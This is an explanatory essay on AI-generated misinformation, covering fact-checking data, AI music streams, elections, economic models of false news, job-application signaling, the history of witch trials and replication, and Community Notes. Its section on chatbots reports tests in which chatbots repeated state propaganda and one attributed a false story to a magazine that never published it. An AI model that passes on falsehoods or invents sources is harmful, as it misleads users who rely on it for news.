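Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, worked with the University of Westminster to analyse 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. The resulting report, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, rated 94 of them substantially misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. It rated 46 as having substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as financial loss or social unrest, and the other 66 as having little or none.

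People saw these items tens of millions of times. Fifty million views would be less than one per UK resident over fifteen months. The total for all AI-generated misinformation must be higher, because the sample was not meant to be complete. But the sample probably includes some of the most widely seen items, since a fake that nobody notices is unlikely to reach a fact-checker.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. Fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, so this figure doesn't measure AI-generated falsehoods as a share of what is produced or of what people see. It does show that AI-generated material now takes up a good deal of fact-checkers' time, some of which they could spend on misleading claims made without AI.

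### AI music on Deezer

Streaming services can count both uploads and plays, so music allows an unusually clear comparison between how much machine-made content is supplied and how much people hear. Deezer (2026) says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, although they make up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

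People listen to AI-generated tracks even less than the tracks' share of streams suggests. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, typically automated plays intended to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, plays by real listeners could make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The comparison is somewhat biased against new tracks because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of familiar songs. New music by people must therefore also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. A better test would compare streams of AI-generated and human-made tracks uploaded on the same day.

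Deezer also labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Listeners may play few of these tracks because they dislike them or because they rarely come across them, and we can't tell which from the figures. In the supply equation, Deezer's policy keeps *m* (new messages' share of views) low even as uploads rise.

Other platforms may not do this for text or video. Drolsbach and colleagues found that among misleading posts on X, AI-generated ones got slightly more views than the others. Deezer can also usually recognize AI-generated music, whereas a platform that wanted to treat AI-written posts the same way would often fail to identify them. The tracks also aren't false claims, and people may choose music differently from news. Someone who enjoys familiar singers has no particular reason to try an unknown one, but someone worried about a local hospital may search for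 any news about it.

### Elections since 2024

Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI had directly altered the outcome of any major election in 2024, including the US presidential election. They did find bot farms imitating voters, and warned that AI-generated content could erode trust in information generally.

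This finding is consistent with the low exposure of earlier years, but conclusive evidence that AI changed an election's winner is a demanding standard for harm. Few elections are close enough for a small change in votes to alter the result, and researchers rarely have a comparable electorate that didn't see the false content. AI could have changed some people's votes in many countries without researchers being able to show that it changed a winner.

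When people see false content matters, as well as how much of it they see. Three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation) falsely showed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*. Connolly won, but a single video could lose a candidate votes if supporters see it on the way to the polling station, even if it is a tiny share of everything people watched during the campaign. In a British poll reported in the same article, 3% of people said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated.

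### Chatbots as a new channel

The exposure studies of 2016 and 2020 covered feeds, websites and television. People now also get information by asking a chatbot, and nearly one in four Americans have used AI in place of a search engine, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*. This gives propagandists a way to reach people who would never visit their websites, because a chatbot can repeat the contents of a false article that no person has read.

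The Pravda network, whose main audience seems to be software, publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, according to a study cited by the Daily Declaration (2025), which adds that the true number is probably higher.

Chatbots repeated false claims in 32% of their answers in a 2024 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots 57 questions each about false stories from a network of fake American newspapers. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) links the stories to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. Of the 570 answers, 152 contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated the false claim with a disclaimer, according to figures reproduced by BHRRC, a business and human rights organization. The chatbots debunked the claim in 245 answers and refused to respond in 144.

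In the summer of 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots as well as search engines. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots pointed out that the question's premise was wrong.

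The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that they failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), while search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The remaining chatbot answers were mixed. In one, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

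NPR judged the search engines fairly generously, failing a page of results only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood. A page with one good link passed even if most users would click on a different one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which could make the average worse than what people see on Google. With only 15 narratives, a few difficult ones could also account for much of the difference.

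The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They left the narratives unchallenged more often than the ordinary links below them did, though NPR found large differences between companies. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and usually debunked the claim, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually didn't. Summaries may affect exposure more than chatbots do, because people see them without asking for them and Google's users can't turn them off.

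Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. This is a fair point about exposure, because the test measured how often a tool fails when someone asks about propaganda, and most people never ask. If 10,000 people asked chatbots about the monastery and 6.7% got an answer that supported the Russian account, 670 people would have received propaganda from a chatbot, probably far fewer than saw the original posts.

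Other tests have been less favourable. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study of four leading chatbots found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. This standard is stricter than NPR's, which considered only the central claim. An answer can correctly reject a rumour about voting machines but give the wrong election date, which may harm a voter more than believing the rumour would.

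NewsGuard had already investigated all the narratives in the NPR test, which may have made them easier for the chatbots. Abu-Fadel describes later research by Wack and others in which AI models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had, so they failed more than three times as often on unchecked claims. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the gap. But NPR reports that models also give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

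This gives propagandists a reason to write about subjects nobody else covers, where a few hundred cheaply produced articles might be most of what a chatbot can find. It also means a chatbot can pass on a fact-check to people who would never have read it. But when Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, several repeated the misinformation both before and after the charity published its checks.

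## How audiences respond when false or cheap messages become common

People who rarely meet false stories have little reason to check what they read. If false stories become common, people may check more, and each false story will then do less well. This is frequency dependence, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is. The selection model left out this effect because it treated *a*, the relative fitness of false messages, as fixed.

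### When checking is worth the trouble

In a simple example, a reader gains one point by sharing a true story and loses two by sharing a false one. The reader knows what share *x* of stories are false but can't tell which ones without checking. Checking always gives the right answer, but it takes away between zero and one point, with readers spread evenly across that range.

Sharing without checking earns 1 − 3*x* points on average. Checking first earns 1 − *x* minus the cost of checking, and ignoring the story earns nothing. If each reader picks the best option, the results are as follows:

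| False share of stories | Readers who check | Readers who share a given false story | Readers who share a given true story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

As long as less than a third of stories are false, each additional false story makes other false stories less successful without hurting true ones. If false stories would get 1.7 times as many copies as true ones without checking, checking cancels that advantage once about 21% of stories are false. False stories then spread easily while they are rare but can't take over by copying alone.

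When more than one third of stories are false, readers who don't check stop sharing anything. False stories then don't spread, but true stories reach fewer readers too. As the false share rises further, fewer people check, because they would have to go through too many false stories to find a true one.

The audience's response also limits what cheap production can achieve. If a false story needs 80 sharers out of 100 readers to cover its cost, producers will stop adding false stories when they make up 10% of all stories. If it needs only 40, they will stop at 30%. Even if false stories cost nothing, producers who want sharers gain nothing by raising the false share above a third.

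These readers are unusually capable because they know how common falsehoods are and their checks never fail. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people hardly noticed when an AI's claims were inaccurate. Readers who don't notice errors may not learn that errors have become more common.

Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024) study a more detailed version of this problem in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News*. Users arrive on a platform one at a time, and each draws a story at random from those in circulation. Users want to share stories that are both true and interesting. Each user sees how interesting the story is, considers the current mix of true and false stories, and decides how much attention to give to judging whether it is true. Sharing a story puts more copies of it into circulation, so each decision slightly changes the mix that later users face.

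Over time, the share of false stories on a platform settles at a stable level. Under some conditions that level is always the same, but under others there are several possible levels. Two platforms that start out identical can then end up with very different shares of false stories, depending on which stories early users happen to see.

If false stories become more believable, users adjust their attention in ways that partly offset the change, but if false stories become cheaper to produce, these adjustments can make the effect larger. The simple example suggests one way this might happen. Once readers start ignoring unchecked stories, accurate writers lose part of their audience. If some of them stop writing, the share of false stories rises, and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

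### Filtering through repeated sharing

People who pass on stories can also filter them for the next person. McAdams (2025), in *Social Attention and Information Transmission*, studies people who divide their attention between original sources, such as newspapers, and one another. As in *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*, they use private hints about whether a story is true to decide whether to keep it, and they may later pass it on. If believing a false story does them twice as much harm as knowing a true one does them good, they keep only stories that seem at least two-thirds likely to be true.

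The effect of filtering accumulates as stories are passed on. If half of original stories are true, and people keep 80% of the true stories they hear and 40% of the false ones, then 67% of the stories they keep are true. If they pass those on and their listeners filter at the same rates, the figure rises to 80%, and it reaches 89% after a third round. McAdams proves that the accuracy of what people know rises towards a stable long-run level. As other people become more reliable, listening to them becomes more worthwhile. If people don't forget stories too quickly, they eventually get most of their information from one another.

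The filter is strongest when the share of stories that are true equals the threshold for keeping a story, which is two thirds in this example. When nearly every story is true, people keep almost all of them, including the few false ones. When nearly every story is false, they keep almost none. In both cases, true and false stories fare about equally.

McAdams then adds "attractive" stories, which people keep whether or not they seem true. He assumes that half of the original stories are attractive and that these are as accurate as the rest. In the long run, more than half of the stories people know are attractive, and these are no more accurate than the original stories. The other stories also become less accurate than they would have been without attractive ones. Attractive stories take up much of people's conversation, so the others are passed on, and therefore filtered, fewer times.

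In McAdams's model, content biases can harm accuracy even if false stories are no more attractive than true ones, because an attractive feature replaces people's judgement of a story. The content-bias formula gave falsehood no advantage in that case because an attractive feature only added to a story's appeal, without changing how carefully people judged it. Real readers probably fall somewhere between these assumptions, since even a thrilling story can seem too ridiculous to repeat.

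In another extension, some people are partisans who value stories that favour their side. Everyone else does best to ignore them, and so keeps the full benefit of filtering. Strong partisans listen only to each other, and the stories they know are less accurate. Moderate partisans also listen to people outside their group, which can make their stories considerably more accurate.

The filter depends on people having separate hints. If a well-written fake misleads most readers in the same way, a story that has passed through ten people may be little more reliable than one that has passed through one person. This model also leaves out how producers respond to lower costs, a response that reduced accuracy in *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*.

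### When accurate producers lose their income

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, focus on news producers. In their model, producers earn money when people visit them, as newspapers do from advertising. A share ω of readers can always tell truth from lies, and the rest never can. A lie costs a fraction θ as much as a true report.

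If both groups of readers value information equally, the condition for producers to publish only the truth simplifies to

ω + θ > 1

If 60% of readers can spot lies and a lie costs half as much as the truth, the sum is 1.1 and nobody lies. As lies get cheaper, the sum falls below 1 and lies become profitable. The false share of new reports is then

*P* = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how much more time people spend on news when there is more of it. With σ = 0.5, the value Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their illustrations, *P* is 59% when lies cost 30% as much as the truth and 97% when they cost 10% as much.

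Their model also has frequency dependence. When true reports are scarce, discerning readers spend more time on each one, so some producers return to telling the truth. This stops the false share from rising beyond *P*. But *P* can be very high, because the proportion of discerning readers stays fixed no matter how many lies readers encounter. In the checking example, by contrast, readers respond to more falsehood by checking messages or ignoring those they haven't checked.

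AI summaries also reduce producers' income if people read them instead of visiting the source. Producers then report less, and the stock of accurate information shrinks as old news goes out of date. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that reporting becomes very expensive when there is little existing information to build on. If the stock falls below some level, new reporting can't replace what goes out of date, and the stock shrinks to nothing. This could happen even if the loss of income is temporary.

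In a model with illustrative values, raising the share of reading time that goes through AI from 20% to 40% cuts the stock of accurate information by about a fifth, and above roughly 50% the stock collapses. Because the values are only illustrative, these results aren't forecasts. Websites that publish lies for advertising money lose visitors too, so the loss of traffic reduces the amount of accurate news without raising the false share of new reports.

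*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8%. A site funded by subscriptions may lose much less income than one funded by advertising, but the Stiglitz model does not include subscriptions.

Liu and Zhu's model also predicts that readers with only a loose attachment to a publication will switch to AI summaries once the summaries are reliable enough. The publication would then have less reason to report facts that matter to everyone and more reason to cater to its loyal readers. Accurate reporting could survive but become narrower and more polarized. The effect is weaker when many publications compete.

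Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, also conclude that cheaper AI increases the supply of low-quality content. They reach this conclusion by assuming that AI can replace people in low-quality work but can only assist them in high-quality work. This assumption seems reasonable for investigative reporting, but less so for an organization that can reuse facts it has already checked.

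These models reach different conclusions mainly because they hold different things fixed. McAdams's 2025 model lets people choose whom to listen to but keeps the accuracy of original stories constant, so it can't show less accurate stories overwhelming an audience's good judgement. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet let producers respond to costs but don't let readers become more careful. Their producers also have no reputation to lose, so lying today doesn't affect later profits, and they acknowledge that changing this could matter. Their result is best read as what could happen if readers don't adapt and liars suffer no lasting consequences.

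### The retracted model of information overload

In June 2017, Filippo Menczer and his co-authors published a model in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to show that overloaded readers would spread low-quality content as readily as good content, even if they preferred good content. The simulated users could look at only a few of the many messages they received, so they often missed the better ones. Dozens of news outlets covered the model.

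The journal retracted the paper on 7 January 2019. The team cited a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling, according to the editor's note on Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*. Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that the researchers found the errors themselves and asked for the retraction.

The corrected model contradicts the famous claim. According to the retraction note, quoted by IFLScience, low-quality messages "do not become popular" in the revised results, while the popularity of high-quality ones varies much more widely. The researchers stood by their other results, including that overload makes users worse at favouring high-quality messages. Menczer told Lee that limited attention doesn't seem enough on its own to explain why misinformation goes viral, though he still thought it was an important factor.

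Overload can therefore weaken readers' preference for accurate messages without reversing it. A large inflow of new messages has a similar effect in the supply equation. Low-quality messages win only if something else favours them, such as the appeal of a falsehood or a network of fake accounts.

### Job applications before and after language models

When messages become easy to produce, people may stop relying on signs of quality that used to take effort. The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Before language models, a proposal that responded closely to the job description was a sign of a stronger applicant, because weaker applicants found it harder to write one.

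Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score proposals against the job descriptions, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience.

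The tailoring questions counted double, and the researchers scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A proposal scored zero on tailoring if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same applicant. In a small test, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Applicants took an average of about a minute and a half from first opening the job description to submitting the application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation above average improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers valued the tailoring, while the general qualities had no detectable effect. When the same person spent longer on an application, the score usually rose. Among those hired, people with higher scores were more likely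 to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Employers can't see who has used it. Galdin and Silbert compared the period before ChatGPT with the period after March 2024:

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the website's tool) |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
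| Did the score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Did time spent predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

Careful applicants still did better work, but employers could no longer recognize them from their proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Scores also varied more than before, so the proposals had not become identical, but employers could no longer learn much about the applicants from the differences.

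Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and used it to simulate hiring if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, the least able fifth were hired 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they did badly when applicants could compete only on price and visible characteristics. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

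These gains and losses come from a simulation in which the signal disappears completely. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same website during the tool's first five months. They measured tailoring more simply, by shared keywords. The correlation between tailoring and employer contact fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work.

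Those employers adapted quickly, as frequency dependence would predict. But tailoring a letter also became less valuable for applicants who hadn't used the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Employers relied more on applicants' records on the website instead, and the correlation between those records and being contacted rose by 22%. This presumably favours established workers over newcomers.

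Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though they caution that the long-term effects may differ. By switching to other information, employers may have prevented some of the harm that Galdin and Silbert simulated. Overall figures could also stay the same even if less able people got more of the jobs.

Readers judge claims about the world by signs of effort, much as employers judge job applications. A detailed letter that answers someone's particular worry about a hospital used to suggest that the writer had made some effort. If anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, a careful doctor who writes one unaided also gets less credit for it.

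### The cost of general distrust

Readers who can't tell accurate messages from false ones may become suspicious of both. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced Americans' belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labeling individual false stories can avoid casting doubt on everything else, but someone has to identify those stories first.

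In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation and news coverage of the problem in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate claims seem less credible.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common falsehood is. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue that because misinformation is a small part of most people's news, raising trust in reliable news can do more good than further reducing belief in misinformation. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 stories a person sees are false, and that the person believes 30% of the false stories and 60% of the true ones. They believe 15 false stories and 570 true ones. Persuading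 them to reject every false story would remove 15 false beliefs, while raising their acceptance of true stories from 60% to 62% would add 19 accurate ones.

A warning about false stories can backfire when few stories are false. For example, a warning might lower belief in false stories from 30% to 20% and in true ones from 60% to 59%. If people see 1,000 stories and 50 are false, the warning prevents five false beliefs but also between nine and ten true ones. If half the stories were false, it would prevent 50 false beliefs and five true ones. More suspicion may therefore be a mistake for most people now but sensible for someone whose feed is full of fabrications, or for everyone if the share of false stories they see grows a great deal.

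This calculation treats every belief as equally important, but a false belief that a vaccine is deadly may do more harm than ten true beliefs about a council budget do good. Trust also helps only if people trust sources that deserve it. The vaccine study showed that misleading stories from respected newspapers can do considerable harm.

People may become more suspicious of some sources than others. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment by Campante and colleagues (2025) in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources. If that response is common, the spread of falsehoods could bring readers to accurate publications and offset some of the income they lose to AI summaries. A new publication that is just as accurate would benefit less because, like newcomers on Freelancer.com, it would lack a track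 record.

General suspicion also helps people who want to deny something true. A politician caught in a real scandal can claim the evidence is fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*). Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then saw different responses from the politician.

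In experiments, falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party. It worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so the harm was mostly limited to the scandal itself. They were largely ineffective when participants had seen video of the scandal. But these experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was common, and denials may work better against video once people know how easily anyone can fake it.

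## Verification: checking claims, from early print to Community Notes

General suspicion lowers belief in true and false claims together. Checking can separate them, but someone has to do the work. How much a system of checking achieves depends on what each check costs, how long readers wait for the result, and its coverage, meaning the share of false messages that anyone checks. Delay and coverage multiply:

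share of false sharing prevented = coverage × share of sharing still to come × reduction after the check

Suppose fact-checkers check 20% of false posts, publish each check after three quarters of the post's sharing has happened, and halve the sharing that remains. They would then prevent 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the sharing of false posts. Cancelling even a 10% copying advantage for false posts would require preventing 9%. Checking twice as many posts would double the effect, as would publishing checks when half of the sharing is still to come.

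### Why people check too little

Checking a claim is a public good, because one person does the work and many others benefit. A reader who spends ten minutes finding out that a story about a hospital is false, and so doesn't share it, spares everyone who would have received it next. But the reader gains nothing from this benefit to others, and so has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to spend the ten minutes.

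Cisternas and Vásquez (2022) model this problem in *Misinformation in Social Media*. As in the earlier example of checking, users can share a story unchecked, check it first or ignore it, but here the loss from sharing a false story varies from person to person. A new story circulates for one round, and for a second if someone shares it. Users can't see whether the person who shared a story had checked it.

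Let *q* be the false share of new stories, as in the supply equation, *U* the share of users who share without checking, and *V* the share who check first. The false share of the stories in circulation is then

*x* = *q*(1 + *U*) / (1 + *U* + (1 − *q*)*V*)

Checkers pass on only true stories, so a larger *V* lowers *x* for everybody.

As an example with invented numbers, let 65% of new stories be false, let a true share be worth 1 point, and let checking cost 0.4. Three users in ten lose only half a point by sharing a falsehood, so they always share unchecked. The other seven lose 2 points and never take that risk. They will check only if the story is true often enough to repay the cost:

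| | Nobody checks | Seven in ten check |
|---|---|---|
| False share of stories in circulation | 65% | 55% |
| Average gain from a check | 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 |

Widespread checking and no checking are both self-sustaining. If nobody else checks, too few stories are true for checking to be worth the effort, but if most people check, enough are. Two platforms with the same users and the same flow of falsehood could therefore end up with most people checking on one and nobody checking on the other.

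Lowering the cost of checking can remove the bad outcome, in which no one checks. If the cost in this example fell from 0.4 to 0.3, checking would be worthwhile even for someone who expected no one else to check. A smaller cut, to 0.36, would not remove that outcome.

Cisternas and Vásquez prove that whenever users check at all, they check less than would be best for users as a group. Some free-ride on others' checking, because sharing without checking is safer when fewer false stories circulate. Filters that remove falsehoods before anyone sees them also lead users to check less, although the share of stories that are false still falls overall. Labelling stories confirmed as true raises the share of false stories among the unlabelled ones, because it removes true stories from that group.

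In the model, checks never fail and everyone dislikes spreading falsehoods. A partisan who didn't mind spreading them would have no reason to check, however easy checking was.

### Printing and the witch trials

Printing made copies cheap long before anyone had an efficient way to check the claims in them. Printers published witch-hunting manuals as well as scholarship. The most influential manual was *Malleus Maleficarum* (1487), in which the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer described witches as a conspiracy in league with the devil and told magistrates how to investigate and convict them. Printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft, and about 45,000 of them died.

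Belief in witchcraft was much older than printing, so the manuals can't be the only cause of the witch trials. But the timing of trials in 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire suggests that the manuals contributed. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30% higher when printers had produced roughly three editions in the previous ten years instead of one. Trials in nearby cities also raised the odds, as did close trade links with other well-connected cities.

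The evidence about the book is weaker than the evidence about neighbours. The number of recent editions varied by year but not by city, so anything else that changed over those decades could explain part of the association. Cities near a press were also no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, though copies could have reached the distant cities too.

Kramer's manual looked as if someone had checked it. Editions carried an endorsement from theologians at Cologne, a papal bull and an imperial decree, which gave it prestige but didn't test any of its claims. The procedures it recommended then produced apparent evidence for those claims. Judges tortured suspects until they confessed and named accomplices, and magistrates in the next town could take each conviction as further proof that the conspiracy was real.

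The physician Johann Weyer attacked the witch trials in print in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued in 1631 that torture would make anyone confess. But the mass trials at Würzburg and Bamberg took place in the 1620s and early 1630s, more than sixty years after Weyer's book. A reader who owned both Kramer's book and Weyer's had no easy way to tell which was right.

Correction took about two centuries from Kramer's first edition, and courts did more than books to end the persecution. After a panic in the Basque country, the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías re-examined the confessions and found no solid evidence behind them, and in 1614 the Inquisition tightened its rules of proof. The Parlement of Paris, an appeal court, began routinely reviewing witchcraft sentences in the 1620s and overturned many. Louis XIV restricted prosecutions in 1682, and Britain repealed its witchcraft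 law in the 1730s.

These courts could demand evidence and overrule local judges who lacked it. An educated local government was not enough to prevent trials. Self-governing imperial cities, which were more likely than most to have legal experts at hand, had nearly six times other cities' odds of a first trial. Historians also give weight to religious war and weak central authority, so better standards of proof don't fully explain the decline.

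### Experiments and replication

Early experimental scientists tried to make checking part of how claims were accepted. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took a motto that means roughly "take nobody's word for it". Robert Boyle, one of its founders, performed air-pump experiments in front of witnesses and published long descriptions so that others could repeat them. Few could, because the pumps were expensive and leaked, and a written description was rarely enough to build one that worked.

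Scientists still have little reason to pay for such checks, since a journal will usually give more credit for a new finding than for a repeat of someone else's. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled what this does to research methods over time. Each simulated laboratory has a power *W*, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and an effort *e*, which is the care it puts into avoiding mistakes. Its rate of false positives is

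α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

In a model of competing laboratories, only one hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but complete fewer studies. They earn credit for positive results. From time to time a laboratory closes, and a copy of one that has earned a lot of credit replaces it, with small random changes to its methods.

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, they would report 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results would be wrong. When effort can evolve, it falls towards its minimum, because laboratories that put in less effort publish more and are copied more often by the next generation. At an effort of 1, the false-positive rate is 67%, and 88% of positive results are wrong.

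No laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's model cheats or tries to cut corners. They also let laboratories repeat one another's work and penalized those whose findings failed to replicate. This slowed but did not stop the decline in research quality, because some careless laboratories escaped a check and outcompeted the rest. When they reviewed actual behavioural research, they found that statistical power had not improved in about fifty years, although methodologists had complained about low power throughout that time.

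Psychologists began to measure the damage on a large scale only in the 2010s. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the originals and 36% of the repeats.

The reform with the clearest measured effect is the registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the study's results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that it probably also reflects a real change in what gets published.

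It is harder to show that newer findings are more reliable. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported a high replication rate for studies that followed the reformers' advice, and they recommended practices including preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper the next year, partly because the researchers had wrongly stated that their main analysis was preregistered.

### Professional fact-checkers

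Fact-checks change beliefs when people read them. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading one reduced belief in the false claim by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and much of the effect lasted more than two weeks.

The main weakness of professional fact-checking is its limited coverage. A single check can take anywhere from hours to weeks, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street. Fact-checkers therefore have to choose which claims to check, and they never flagged the vaccine stories that did the most damage on Facebook. In 2025 Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system modelled on X's Community Notes.

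### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

Volunteers rate one another's notes on X posts as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide. The system instead fits an equation to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from whom they have agreed with before, without using political labels, and the inferred viewpoints line up closely with left and right. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the model attributes the difference to the raters' viewpoints, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if that score passes a threshold.

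For example, suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. If 90% of the left-leaning raters and 10% of the right-leaning raters find the first note helpful, it gets 82 votes. If 70% of each group find the second note helpful, it gets 70. Counting votes would put the first note ahead. The equation scores the first note roughly as if a balanced audience had given it 50% approval, so it ranks the second note higher.

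The calculation also pulls every note's score towards zero until the note has enough ratings, so in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to appear. Most notes are never classified as helpful or unhelpful. R Street counted 423,915 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and X showed 40,791 of them, which is just under 10%, or about 200 a day across the whole platform. Among notes written by people, 79.5% were still waiting for more ratings.

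Notes that did get a verdict typically got one about six hours after someone wrote them, and one in ten took nearly two days or longer. The posts had already been circulating for some time when the notes were written.

Agreement is hardest to reach where the stakes are high. In R Street's data, X showed only 5.7% of human-written political notes. The research organization ISD looked at more than a year of notes and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit its effect on polarizing subjects. Political notes may be worse on average, but a true correction can also fail because the side it embarrasses rejects it.

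People share a post much less once a note is visible. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites Slaughter and colleagues' estimate that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears, and Chuai and colleagues' estimate that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Chuai and colleagues also found that the odds of an author deleting the post roughly double.

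Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduce reposts over a post's whole life by much less, about 12%. Given the 46% reduction after a note is attached, this implies that roughly three quarters of the sharing had happened before the note arrived.

Community Notes works well on the posts it reaches, but most misleading posts never get a visible note, and those that do usually get it late. This helps to explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant overall reduction in engagement when X introduced the programme. That study looked at misleading posts in general, while the larger estimates describe only posts that received a visible note.

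### AI note writers

Community Notes has a limited supply of volunteers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted between 30,000 and 40,000 note writers a month in 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI accounts that write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the rule that AI may write notes but only people may rate them.

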